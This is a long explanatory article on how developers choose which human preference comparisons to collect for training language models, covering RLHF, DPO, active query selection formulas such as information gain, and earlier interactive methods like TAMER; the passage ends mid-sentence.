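# Choosing which comparisons to ask people for when training language models

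## What has to be decided when collecting human preferences?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. After that, they usually train it on preferences. A person reads two answers to the same question and says which is better, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known version of this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. It suits tasks where nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Readers can prefer one such poem to another even though there is no answer key.

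The modern procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the procedure to text. People's time is the expensive part. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, so collectors have good reason to choose comparisons carefully.

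### One round of preference training

In one task from Ziegler and colleagues, a language model summarises a Reddit post. The post is the prompt. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that produces an action (here, a response) in a given situation. Because the policy picks each word partly at random, it can produce several different summaries of the same post. A rater reads the post and several summaries, then picks the best summary. The prompt and the responses shown make up a preference query, and the rater's choice is its label. Ziegler and colleagues showed four summaries at a time because a rater who has already read the post can judge extra options with little extra effort.

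The policy needs far more feedback than people can give. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 labels for a task, while the policy produced 2 million responses during training. Developers therefore use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which then provides feedback in place of the raters. It is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer at the end that outputs a numerical score for each response.

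Raters supply choices, though, and never scores. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Write d for the score of response A minus the score of response B. Then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

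Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and training pushes the gap in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as strongly. A label that the model already predicts with confidence barely changes it, which is the basic reason to think some queries are worth more than others.

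In the last step, the policy update, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ziegler and colleagues subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text fairly similar to its training data. Developers can stop there, or sample new responses from the updated policy and repeat the process.

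*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model because it computes a response's score from the policy itself. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, so each recorded choice adjusts the policy directly, raising the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

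### The collector's choices

DPO needs labels as much as the older method does. With either method, someone has to decide which prompts to use, which model or models write the responses, which pair of responses the rater sees, who the rater is, and when to update the model.

The choice of prompts determines which tasks the preferences will cover. For *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) drew 200,000 training prompts from an in-house collection that spans writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics and other tasks. They went through the prompts in random order and asked for one comparison on each. They leave it to future work to select the prompts most likely to yield informative feedback.

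The responses may come from the current policy, from the model before preference training, or from unrelated models. Lambert describes an extreme case in the data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025. In each pair, the preferred response comes from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, so the choice of models determines which response counts as better.

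A collector has to choose which pair to show only when there are more responses than the rater will see. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and the collector can pick one at random or follow a rule. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. This rule requires the responses to be rated first, so it doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed.

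The rater can be a hired contractor, a user of the finished product, or an AI judge, which is a model that supplies the label in place of a person. Research papers often use a simulated rater instead. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro scores both responses, converts the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and draws the "human" choice at random with that probability. A simulated rater never gets tired and follows the assumed formula exactly, so a method tested this way may need more labels from real people than the results suggest.

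The last decision is when to collect the comparisons. Offline collection gathers them all before training starts, while online collection gathers them during training, either continuously or in batches. Online schedules vary widely. Asghari and colleagues compare a version that updates both models after every 64 choices with a "periodic" version that gathers 25,600 choices, retrains from the initial models on everything so far, and then samples from the result. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. They found the interleaved system hard to debug and its label quality hard to control, and recommended collecting labels in large batches instead.

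### Where the responses come from, and how the pair is picked

One decision is where the responses come from. On-policy sampling means taking them from the current version of the model being trained. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely than reinforcement learning specialists do, and also count responses from the current family of models as on-policy.

Online and on-policy collection overlap but are not the same. An offline collector who samples from the starting model has on-policy responses for the first update, but after that the policy changes and the data no longer match it. The reward model then has to score text unlike the text it learned from, a problem that Ziegler and colleagues call distributional shift and give as their reason for collecting online. A collector could also be online but off-policy, gathering labels throughout training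 for responses that another model wrote.

The other decision is how to pick a pair from the responses on hand. The collector can pick at random, or can estimate how useful a label would be for each candidate query and send raters the queries with the highest estimates. The second method is called active query selection, and the formula used to make the estimates is called an acquisition function.

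Definitions in the literature do not always separate source from selection. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes online RLHF as the setting where further preference data "can be collected adaptively". That wording covers both a collector who only samples from the newest policy and one who also ranks the candidate pairs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes more clearly between the loop in which a policy gathers new data and improves, and exploration, which is deciding which comparisons will most reduce uncertainty about the reward. It treats exploration as a further requirement for getting the full benefit of the loop.

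A method can be both on-policy and active, as Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system was. It took clips from the agent's own recent behaviour, used several reward models to predict the human choice for many candidate pairs, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Asghari and colleagues do something similar with text. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt. Their plain online method sends the rater two at random, while their "information-directed" method sends the pair on which an ensemble's reward estimates differ most. Their offline baseline always uses random pairs from the starting model.

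Active selection is also possible without on-policy sampling. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) presents BAL-PM, which selects points where the preference model has high epistemic uncertainty while keeping the prompts varied. The paper studies preference datasets and the model fitted to them and leaves policy training as a next step, so there is no current policy to generate responses.

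| | Pair picked at random | Pair picked by a usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses from the current model** | Online method of Asghari and colleagues: two of sixteen fresh responses | Information-directed method of Asghari and colleagues: of sixteen fresh responses, the pair with the most disagreement |
| **Responses from elsewhere** | Offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues: two responses from the starting model | BAL-PM, in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*: points from preference datasets |

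An experiment that compares the top right cell with the bottom left one changes both the source of the responses and the rule for picking them, so either change could explain any saving in labels. Only a comparison within the same row isolates the effect of active selection.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A usefulness score usually relies on some measure of the reward model's uncertainty, but not every kind of uncertainty is suitable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. After three tosses of an unfamiliar coin, for example, nobody can say how strongly it favours heads, but a few hundred more tosses would settle the question. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. If the coin is fair, the next toss is a 50–50 bet no matter how many tosses people have already seen, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

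*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) acknowledges that the difference between uncertainty from randomness and uncertainty from lack of knowledge may not matter when the only task is prediction. It is central to choosing which comparisons to ask people for, because human answers are partly random. When Ziegler and colleagues had several people choose the best of four summaries, two hired labellers agreed 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. Two of the researchers, who knew exactly what they were looking for, agreed only 61% of the time. Christiano and colleagues accounted for such noise in their reward model by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in scores.

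A reward model may give a pair a probability of 0.5 because the two responses are equally good or because it has not learned what raters want. Asghari and colleagues show an example of the first case, in which two answers to a question about the sentiment of a comment are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater might pick either, so the label would carry almost no information. For the same prompt, their method ranks "positive" against "Neutral." highest, and these answers differ in substance. The average can be 0.5 in both cases, but a set of reward estimates can distinguish them. The estimates would all be near 0.5 in the first case, while in the second some might be 0.9 and others 0.1. A rule that selects pairs by the average alone risks choosing many whose labels would be close to random.

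Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that collecting labels in batches would suit active learning well. Yet published accounts of how developers train large models mostly describe the top left cell of the table, where developers sample responses from the current model, or a few recent ones, and have somebody compare them. Why did random comparison of the model's own responses become the usual practice when a more selective method was available from the start? And do the experiments of 2025 and 2026 show that active selection is coming back?

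## How did earlier methods decide which question was most informative?

The problem of choosing which questions to ask people predates language models. It belongs to active learning, a branch of machine learning for when unlabelled examples are plentiful but labels are expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates the possible saving with a program that sorts online posts into baseball and hockey. With 30 labelled posts, the program sorted 73% correctly when those posts were chosen at random, and 81% when they were the ones whose predicted category was least certain.

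An active learner needs a supply of candidate questions and a formula for scoring them. The candidates usually come from a pool of existing examples, but an algorithm can also invent them, which researchers call query synthesis. People may be unable to answer invented questions. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a program generated images of handwritten characters for people to identify, and many contained no recognisable symbol.

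The methods differ mostly in their scoring formulas. Suppose, for example, that four reward models were trained on the same labels and fit them equally well. For each of four pairs of responses, every model gives a probability that the rater will prefer response A to response B.

- **Pair 1:** 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The two responses say the same thing in different words.
- **Pair 2:** 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1. One response is short and the other detailed, and the labels so far fit a taste for brevity as well as a taste for detail.
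- **Pair 3:** 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95. Response A is good and response B is broken.
- **Pair 4:** 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9. Response A is probably better, but the models differ on how much better.

If the collector can afford one label, which pair should the rater see?

### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule, which Lewis and Gale proposed for text classification in 1994, is to ask about the example whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. A more general version scores each candidate by its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

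H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When a question has two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit if the probability p of one answer is 0.5, and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. Ranking questions by entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how close p is to 0.5.

The four models' average predictions for the four pairs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.75, with entropies of 1, 1, 0.29 and 0.81 bits. Uncertainty sampling uses only the average, so it ranks pairs 1 and 2 equally, although only a label for pair 2 would be informative. In practice, people often apply it to a single model, which leaves no differing predictions to compare.

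The error can also repeat, because labelling two responses that really are equally good leaves the prediction near 0.5, and similar pairs stay at the top of the ranking. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites demonstrations of this, in which an entropy-based rule kept selecting points near the boundary between two classes or in regions where the labels were noisy.

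None of this does much harm when the labels have little noise. A careful reader can nearly always tell whether a post is about baseball or hockey, so a probability near 0.5 mostly reflects a lack of data, but human preferences are much noisier.

### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a different rule in 1992. They kept a set of models, called the committee, that all fit the existing labels but represented competing hypotheses, and asked about examples on which the models' predictions differed. The reasoning is that every label should rule out some of the remaining hypotheses, and a question can't do that if they all predict the same answer.

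One way to build a committee is to sample models at random from those consistent with the data. Another is to train each model on a different random resample of the labels. Settles found no general agreement on committee size, but noted that two or three members had worked well in practice.

Vote entropy is one of several ways to measure disagreement. It counts each model's likelier answer as one vote and computes the entropy of the vote shares. For pair 2, the vote is two against two, which gives 1 bit. For pairs 3 and 4, it is unanimous, which gives 0, even though the predictions for pair 4 range from 0.6 to 0.9. For pair 1, every model predicts exactly 0.5, so there is no likelier answer to count. Tiny differences around 0.5 would split the vote and make the models appear to disagree seriously.

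The variance of the predicted preference avoids this by using the probabilities themselves. With M models, predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄,

variance = (1/M) × Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The variances for the four pairs are 0, 0.16, 0 and 0.0125. Pair 2 has by far the highest variance, and pair 1 is correctly rated as uninformative. Christiano and colleagues used this measure in 2017 to choose video clips. It takes little compute, since it needs only one prediction per model, but it is hard to say how much a model would learn from a pair with a variance of 0.16.

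### Expected information gain

The next approach treats the four models as competing hypotheses about what raters want and directly measures how much an answer is expected to narrow them down.

At the start, each of the four models has a 25% probability of being right, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. A rater then sees pair 2 and picks A. Models 1 and 2 had given that answer a probability of 0.9, and models 3 and 4 had given it 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's 25% by the probability it gave to the observed answer, then rescales the results to total 100%. The new probabilities are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, which leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.53 bits. If the rater had picked B, the probabilities would have been reversed and the reduction would have been the same.

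For pair 1, the same calculation changes nothing. Each model gave either answer a probability of 0.5, so all four remain at 25%.

The expected information gain is the average reduction over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. Writing θ for the unknown correct model,

gain = H(θ) − average over answers of H(θ after the answer)

Houlsby and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work, including a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley on the information an experiment provides. The formula is easy to compute with four hypotheses and very hard with a realistic model. The posterior, which is the set of probabilities over all possible parameter values, is usually so complicated that no one can compute its entropy. A direct calculation would also have to update the posterior separately for every candidate question and every possible answer.

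Houlsby and colleagues get around both problems by rearranging the formula. The amount an answer reveals about the correct model equals the amount that knowing the correct model would reveal about the answer, because mutual information is symmetric. That gives

gain = H(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ H(p_m)

which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Everything on the right-hand side concerns a choice between A and B, however many parameters the models have. The same posterior serves for every candidate. They call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

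| | Average prediction | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average of the entropies (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1:** 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pair 2:** 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| **Pair 3:** 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pair 4:** 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

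The entropy of the average is the total uncertainty about the rater's answer. The average of the entropies is the aleatoric uncertainty, the part that would remain even if we knew which model was right. Subtracting it from the total leaves the epistemic uncertainty. Pair 4 shows why this subtraction matters even when the models' predictions differ. Its answer is fairly unpredictable, at 0.81 bits, but nearly all of that is noise already included in every model's prediction, so a label for it gives about a tenth as much information about which model is right as a label for pair 2.

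*Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) points out that uncertainty sampling uses the information-gain formula without its second term. For query by committee, one of the disagreement measures in Settles's survey, which McCallum and Nigam proposed in 1998, is the average divergence between each member's prediction and the committee's average prediction. A few lines of algebra show that this measure equals the full formula above.

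Variance approximates the information gain. When the predictions are close together, the gain is roughly the variance divided by 1.39 × p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction. The same variance therefore gives a larger gain when the average is near 0 or 1. Two models that predict 0.5 and 0.7 have the same variance as two that predict 0.75 and 0.95, but the gains are about 0.03 and 0.06 bits. Both measures pick the same best pair out of the four, and they will often agree elsewhere, but they can rank a long list of candidates differently.

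Houlsby and colleagues extended the method to preferences by treating a comparison as a classification problem whose input is a pair of items. Their model assigns each item a hidden score, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. The scores come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each estimate. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) still uses the same formula to choose which pair of outcomes a decision-maker should compare.

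These methods depend on the committee being a fair sample of the hypotheses consistent with the data. If all four models share the same mistake, they agree, and the formula gives a gain of zero even though a label would expose the mistake. The methods also choose one question at a time, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. This seems to be a smaller problem, since Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that the one-step approach can come close to the best sequence.

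### Information that would change a decision

A question can be very informative and still be useless. Suppose a developer must choose between two policies, X and Y. X is worth 10 according to models 1 and 2, but 4 according to models 3 and 4. Y is worth 6 according to all four. If the models are equally credible, X is worth 7 on average, so the developer would choose X.

Asking about pair 2 first could change that. If the rater picks A, models 1 and 2 become much more credible, the estimated value of X rises to 9.4, and the developer keeps X. If the rater picks B, the estimate for X falls to 4.6 and the developer switches to Y, which has an estimated value of 6. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected result is 7.7 and the question is worth 0.7.

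Now suppose that all four models give Y a score of 3 instead. X's score still falls to 4.6 after the less favourable answer, but that is higher than 3, so the developer chooses X either way. The question therefore has zero value to the developer, even though it still yields 0.53 bits of information about what raters want.

Expected value of information formalises this. For possible decisions a with value U(a),

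value = average over answers of [max over a of E(U(a) after the answer)] − max over a of E(U(a))

The first term is the value the developer expects from making the decision after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected value of the best decision now. Uncertainty matters only if resolving it could change the decision.

The decision-based score is closer to what data collectors want, since a reward model is a means to an end. Houlsby and colleagues accept that final performance is the ultimate objective for most learners, but they prefer information gain for practical reasons. The decision-based score can take a lot of computation, and collectors may not know in advance what the model will face, or may want it to do well by several standards at once.

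Expected error reduction, a related method for classifiers, requires a lot of computation. For every candidate question, the algorithm retrains the model on each possible answer in turn and estimates the retrained model's errors across the whole pool. Settles considers this possibly the most computationally demanding approach he surveys, and most of its applications had been to simple two-way classification.

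A one-step calculation can also undervalue questions. If three answers together would change a decision but no single answer would, the calculation gives each question a value of zero. Information gain would still give each one a positive value.

But because uncertainty sampling and query by committee ignore the decision altogether, they tend to pick outliers, which are strange examples that are hard to predict but resemble nothing else in the data. In preference collection, an outlier might be a pair of garbled responses that the finished model would never produce. In 2008, Settles and Craven published a remedy that takes little computation. It multiplies each candidate's score by the candidate's average similarity to the rest of the pool. This steers questions towards cases that will come up again, although it doesn't measure the value of a decision.

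### Comparisons of behaviour

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli applied these ideas to simulated control tasks such as getting an underpowered car up a hill. Their program showed a simulated expert two short runs, usually ten time steps long, from the same starting point, and the expert picked the one closer to the desired behaviour. The simulated expert chose by comparing each run with those of a hand-designed target policy, and its answers included some random error.

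Wilson and colleagues tested two selection rules. Query by disagreement draws two policies from the current posterior and uses them as a question if their behaviour differs enough. Expected belief change generates candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer is expected to change the posterior most, measured as the total absolute change in probability. The four pairs in the example above would score 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.2, which ranks them in the same order as information gain.

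In the car task, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Active selection also helped a great deal in balancing a pole on a cart. It was only slightly better than random in the other two tasks, swinging a two-link robot into a handstand and keeping a bicycle upright. The robot could already learn the handstand from about 25 random queries, so active selection could not reduce the number by much. In the bicycle task, the starting positions were close to balanced, so good policies were not rare and were easy to tell from bad ones.

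The tenfold saving may come partly from where the policies were drawn, as well as from how the pairs were picked. The random baseline drew both of its policies from the prior, the distribution before any answers had come in. Many of those policies behaved almost identically, so the expert often faced two runs that were hard to distinguish. The active rules drew their policies from the posterior, which every answer had improved. Wilson and colleagues did not test random pairs from the posterior, which would have separated the two effects. Their closest evidence is a comparison of two active rules that both drew from the posterior. Expected belief change had only a slight advantage over query by disagreement in three of the four tasks, and it took about ten times the computing time.

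*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) combined active selection with reinforcement learning from preferences. According to Wilson and colleagues, an earlier system by the same researchers had needed long demonstrations because the expert was in effect comparing how often each policy visited different situations. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) dealt with robot grasping, where no reliable automatic measure of success was available. The researchers asked a human expert about only some of the robot's attempts, and the questions changed as the robot's behaviour changed. The learned reward carried over to a similar task.

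A year later, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, compared several standard scoring formulas and added one called expected policy divergence, which scores a question by how much the answer is expected to change the robot's policy. This is closer to value of information, although a large change in policy is not necessarily an improvement.

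### Questions that people can answer

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues wanted to learn how people would like a car to drive. People find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or give it a numerical score, but most can say which of two manoeuvres they prefer. The method synthesised each pair rather than picking it from a list of recorded drives. It searched the trajectories the car could physically follow to find the two whose comparison would be most useful.

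The reward in this kind of work is a weighted sum of a few features, so learning what someone wants means finding the weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the driving task with four features: how close the car stays to the centre of a lane, how close its speed is to a target, how well it lines up with the road, and how near it comes to another car.

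Sadigh and colleagues selected questions by volume removal. Every possible set of reward weights is a point in a space, and each answer makes some points less plausible. They chose the question whose answer was expected to remove as much of the plausible volume as possible. In their driving simulation, this approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively select questions and methods that did not synthesise them. They also ran a study with real people answering the questions.

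Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in the formula. Volume removal maximises the expected value of 1 − P(answer), where P(answer) is the probability that a given set of weights assigns to the answer the person gives. For a choice between two options, this comes to 2p̄(1 − p̄), which depends only on the average prediction p̄ and is largest when p̄ is 0.5. So volume removal ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling, and it also gives pair 1 and pair 2 the same score.

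Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question offering the same trajectory twice is optimal under volume removal, even though nobody could learn anything from the answer. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question was imperfect and tended to settle on other, more useful ones. Even when the options differ, they may be too close to tell apart. For example, a robot that could move at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

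Information gain removes the problem. The first term in its formula is high when the robot's model cannot predict the person's answer, and the second subtracts the uncertainty the person would have, given their preferences. The formula therefore gives higher scores to questions that are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer, without a separate rule for easiness. Identical options score zero, the lowest possible value.

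Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly generated sets of preferences. The tasks included driving, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. Information gain learned the weights faster on all four. They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In driving and tossing, participants also watched the behaviour that resulted from each method, and they preferred the behaviour from information gain.

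The evidence against random questions is weaker. In the comparison that Bıyık and colleagues report, simulated users gave slightly fewer wrong answers when questions were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random. Information gain's advantage over volume removal was much larger, which implies that volume removal produced more wrong answers than random choice. Actively selecting questions can evidently make them harder to answer than choosing them at random. The human participants had also ranked the features by importance beforehand to encourage consistency, so their answers may have been more consistent than those of ordinary raters.

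The same paper adds an "about equal" answer option, which reduced wrong answers and usually sped up learning. Its method can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, such as one for the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when every remaining question scores below zero. Random selection has no comparable stopping point because it doesn't estimate the value of the next answer.

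### Why the calculations were feasible

These systems had few parameters to learn. The driving, tossing and reaching tasks had four reward weights each, or three for the physical robot arm. Wilson and colleagues learned policies directly, with between 12 and 100 parameters. With so few parameters, a computer can represent the posterior by drawing plausible sets of values, and can redraw them after every answer. Bıyık and colleagues needed only 100 of these sets to score a question.

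Questions were also easy to generate. A simulator can run any behaviour from any starting point, so an algorithm can design a pair to resolve a particular uncertainty, or generate many pairs and search them. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 candidate pairs for their main simulations. Another reason Wilson and colleagues selected pairs actively was that their problem had no natural source of pairs to sample from. Someone collecting comparisons for a language model has such a source, because the model already produces responses to real prompts.

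Even under these conditions, comparisons carry little information. The answer to a two-way question provides at most 1 bit, so 30 answers provide at most 30 bits, or 7.5 for each of four weights. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call preference-based learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous, high-dimensional function from yes-or-no answers, and they propose using demonstrations as well.

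Because each answer gives little information, choosing comparisons well is more attractive, but the choice depends on the posterior over the reward model's parameters. A reward model built from a language model can have billions of parameters, so nobody can compute this posterior exactly. Scoring text comparisons by information gain therefore requires an approximation, such as a handful of networks trained from different starting points. The formula still works on their predictions, but the ranking is reliable only to the extent that the networks disagree about what the labels leave uncertain.

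## What did TAMER and COACH show about feedback on an agent's current behaviour?

Information gain and the other selection formulas need a list of candidate questions to score. Another line of research on learning from people needed no such list, because a person watches an agent and reacts to whatever it does. The best-known methods of this kind are TAMER, from 2009, and COACH, from 2017. They rest on different assumptions about what people mean by "good" and "bad", which matters to anyone storing feedback for later use.

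### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent ignores the game's own score. Its only guide is a model, written Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the trainer's reaction to action a in situation s, which researchers call the state. At every time step, the program does the following:

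1. It adds up the trainer's signals since the last step. Call the total h.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts the model's prediction from h and adjusts the model to shrink the difference.
3. It observes the new state and predicts the trainer's reaction to every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

A total of zero changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped, satisfied with the result.

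The program never plans ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a delayed reward. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already done this, since a person judging a move considers its long-term effects. The feedback is then a direct label on recent behaviour, and fitting Ĥ is ordinary supervised learning.

"Recent" still needs a definition when the agent acts faster than a person can respond. Knox and Stone assume a probability distribution for the trainer's delay and credit each recent action with the probability that the trainer meant it. In one of their tasks, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it, which ran from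 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the signal, gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program compares h with the weighted sum of the predictions for these actions.

Reinforcement learning agents usually try some actions at random to discover better ones. Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the highest predicted rating was enough in their tasks. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted rating eventually falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists.

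Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and nineteen used it to train agents on Mountain Car, a version of the underpowered-car problem that Wilson and colleagues later used. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. An earlier reinforcement learning method had cleared 5 lines at that point and needed 120 games to reach its peak of 50. A variant of it reached about 42 lines in its third game but soon lost the skill. Other methods eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, though it learned nothing in the first 500. Most of TAMER's Tetris trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

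The Mountain Car results were less dramatic. Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. TAMER's agents beat the first version throughout and the second for the first five attempts, after which the second caught up. The agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the second version.

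These experiments measure how much a person's reactions help an agent that would otherwise learn alone. Every trainer watched whatever the agent did, so the experiments don't test whether other behaviour would have been more useful to watch.

### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the state by a weight and adds up the results. That works for hand-designed features but not for raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the input was two screen images totalling 51,200 pixel values.

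Fifteen minutes of human feedback cannot train a large network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues reduced how much the network had to learn from feedback. Before any person took part, they trained part of it to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. The trainer's signals then only had to fit a small network on top. The program also stored every signal, typically about 1,000 in a session, and learned from each one repeatedly, whereas the original TAMER used each signal once. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, so the program spread the credit from each signal over the preceding four seconds of play. A distribution from the earlier work, which put most of the credit within the last second, gave worse results.

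Nine people played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and an expert player's score by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed in the same 15 minutes, and in published results they still failed after 50 to 100 million steps.

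Bowling suits this method unusually well because it has only four actions and anyone can see how many pins fell. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game, but the result does support the premise behind preference training, that people can judge performances they couldn't produce themselves.

### Do trainers judge the action or the improvement?

In TAMER, the model learns H, the trainer's real reaction to each action in each state. Knox and Stone suspected that H changes, because trainers probably expect more as the agent gets better, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

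Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but that could mean the trainers get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for a change from praise to punishment. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the participant set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise).

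The dog was a fixed program, so the feedback did not change its behaviour. In the first two rounds, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take an "alright" route that avoided them but was longer than necessary, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third and last round, every participant saw the same "alright" route.

| What participants saw in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the first step in round three | Median |
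|---|---|---|
| Bad route, so the dog improved | 9.8 | 24 |
| "Alright" route, so nothing changed | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route, so the dog got worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step from the same square drew praise from people who had seen the agent do worse and criticism from the two groups who hadn't. The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent because it depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action. Their account of the experiment doesn't give the number of participants, and ratings varied widely within each group, so the change from praise to criticism is better established than the size of the effect.

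### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a trainer's signal is close to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

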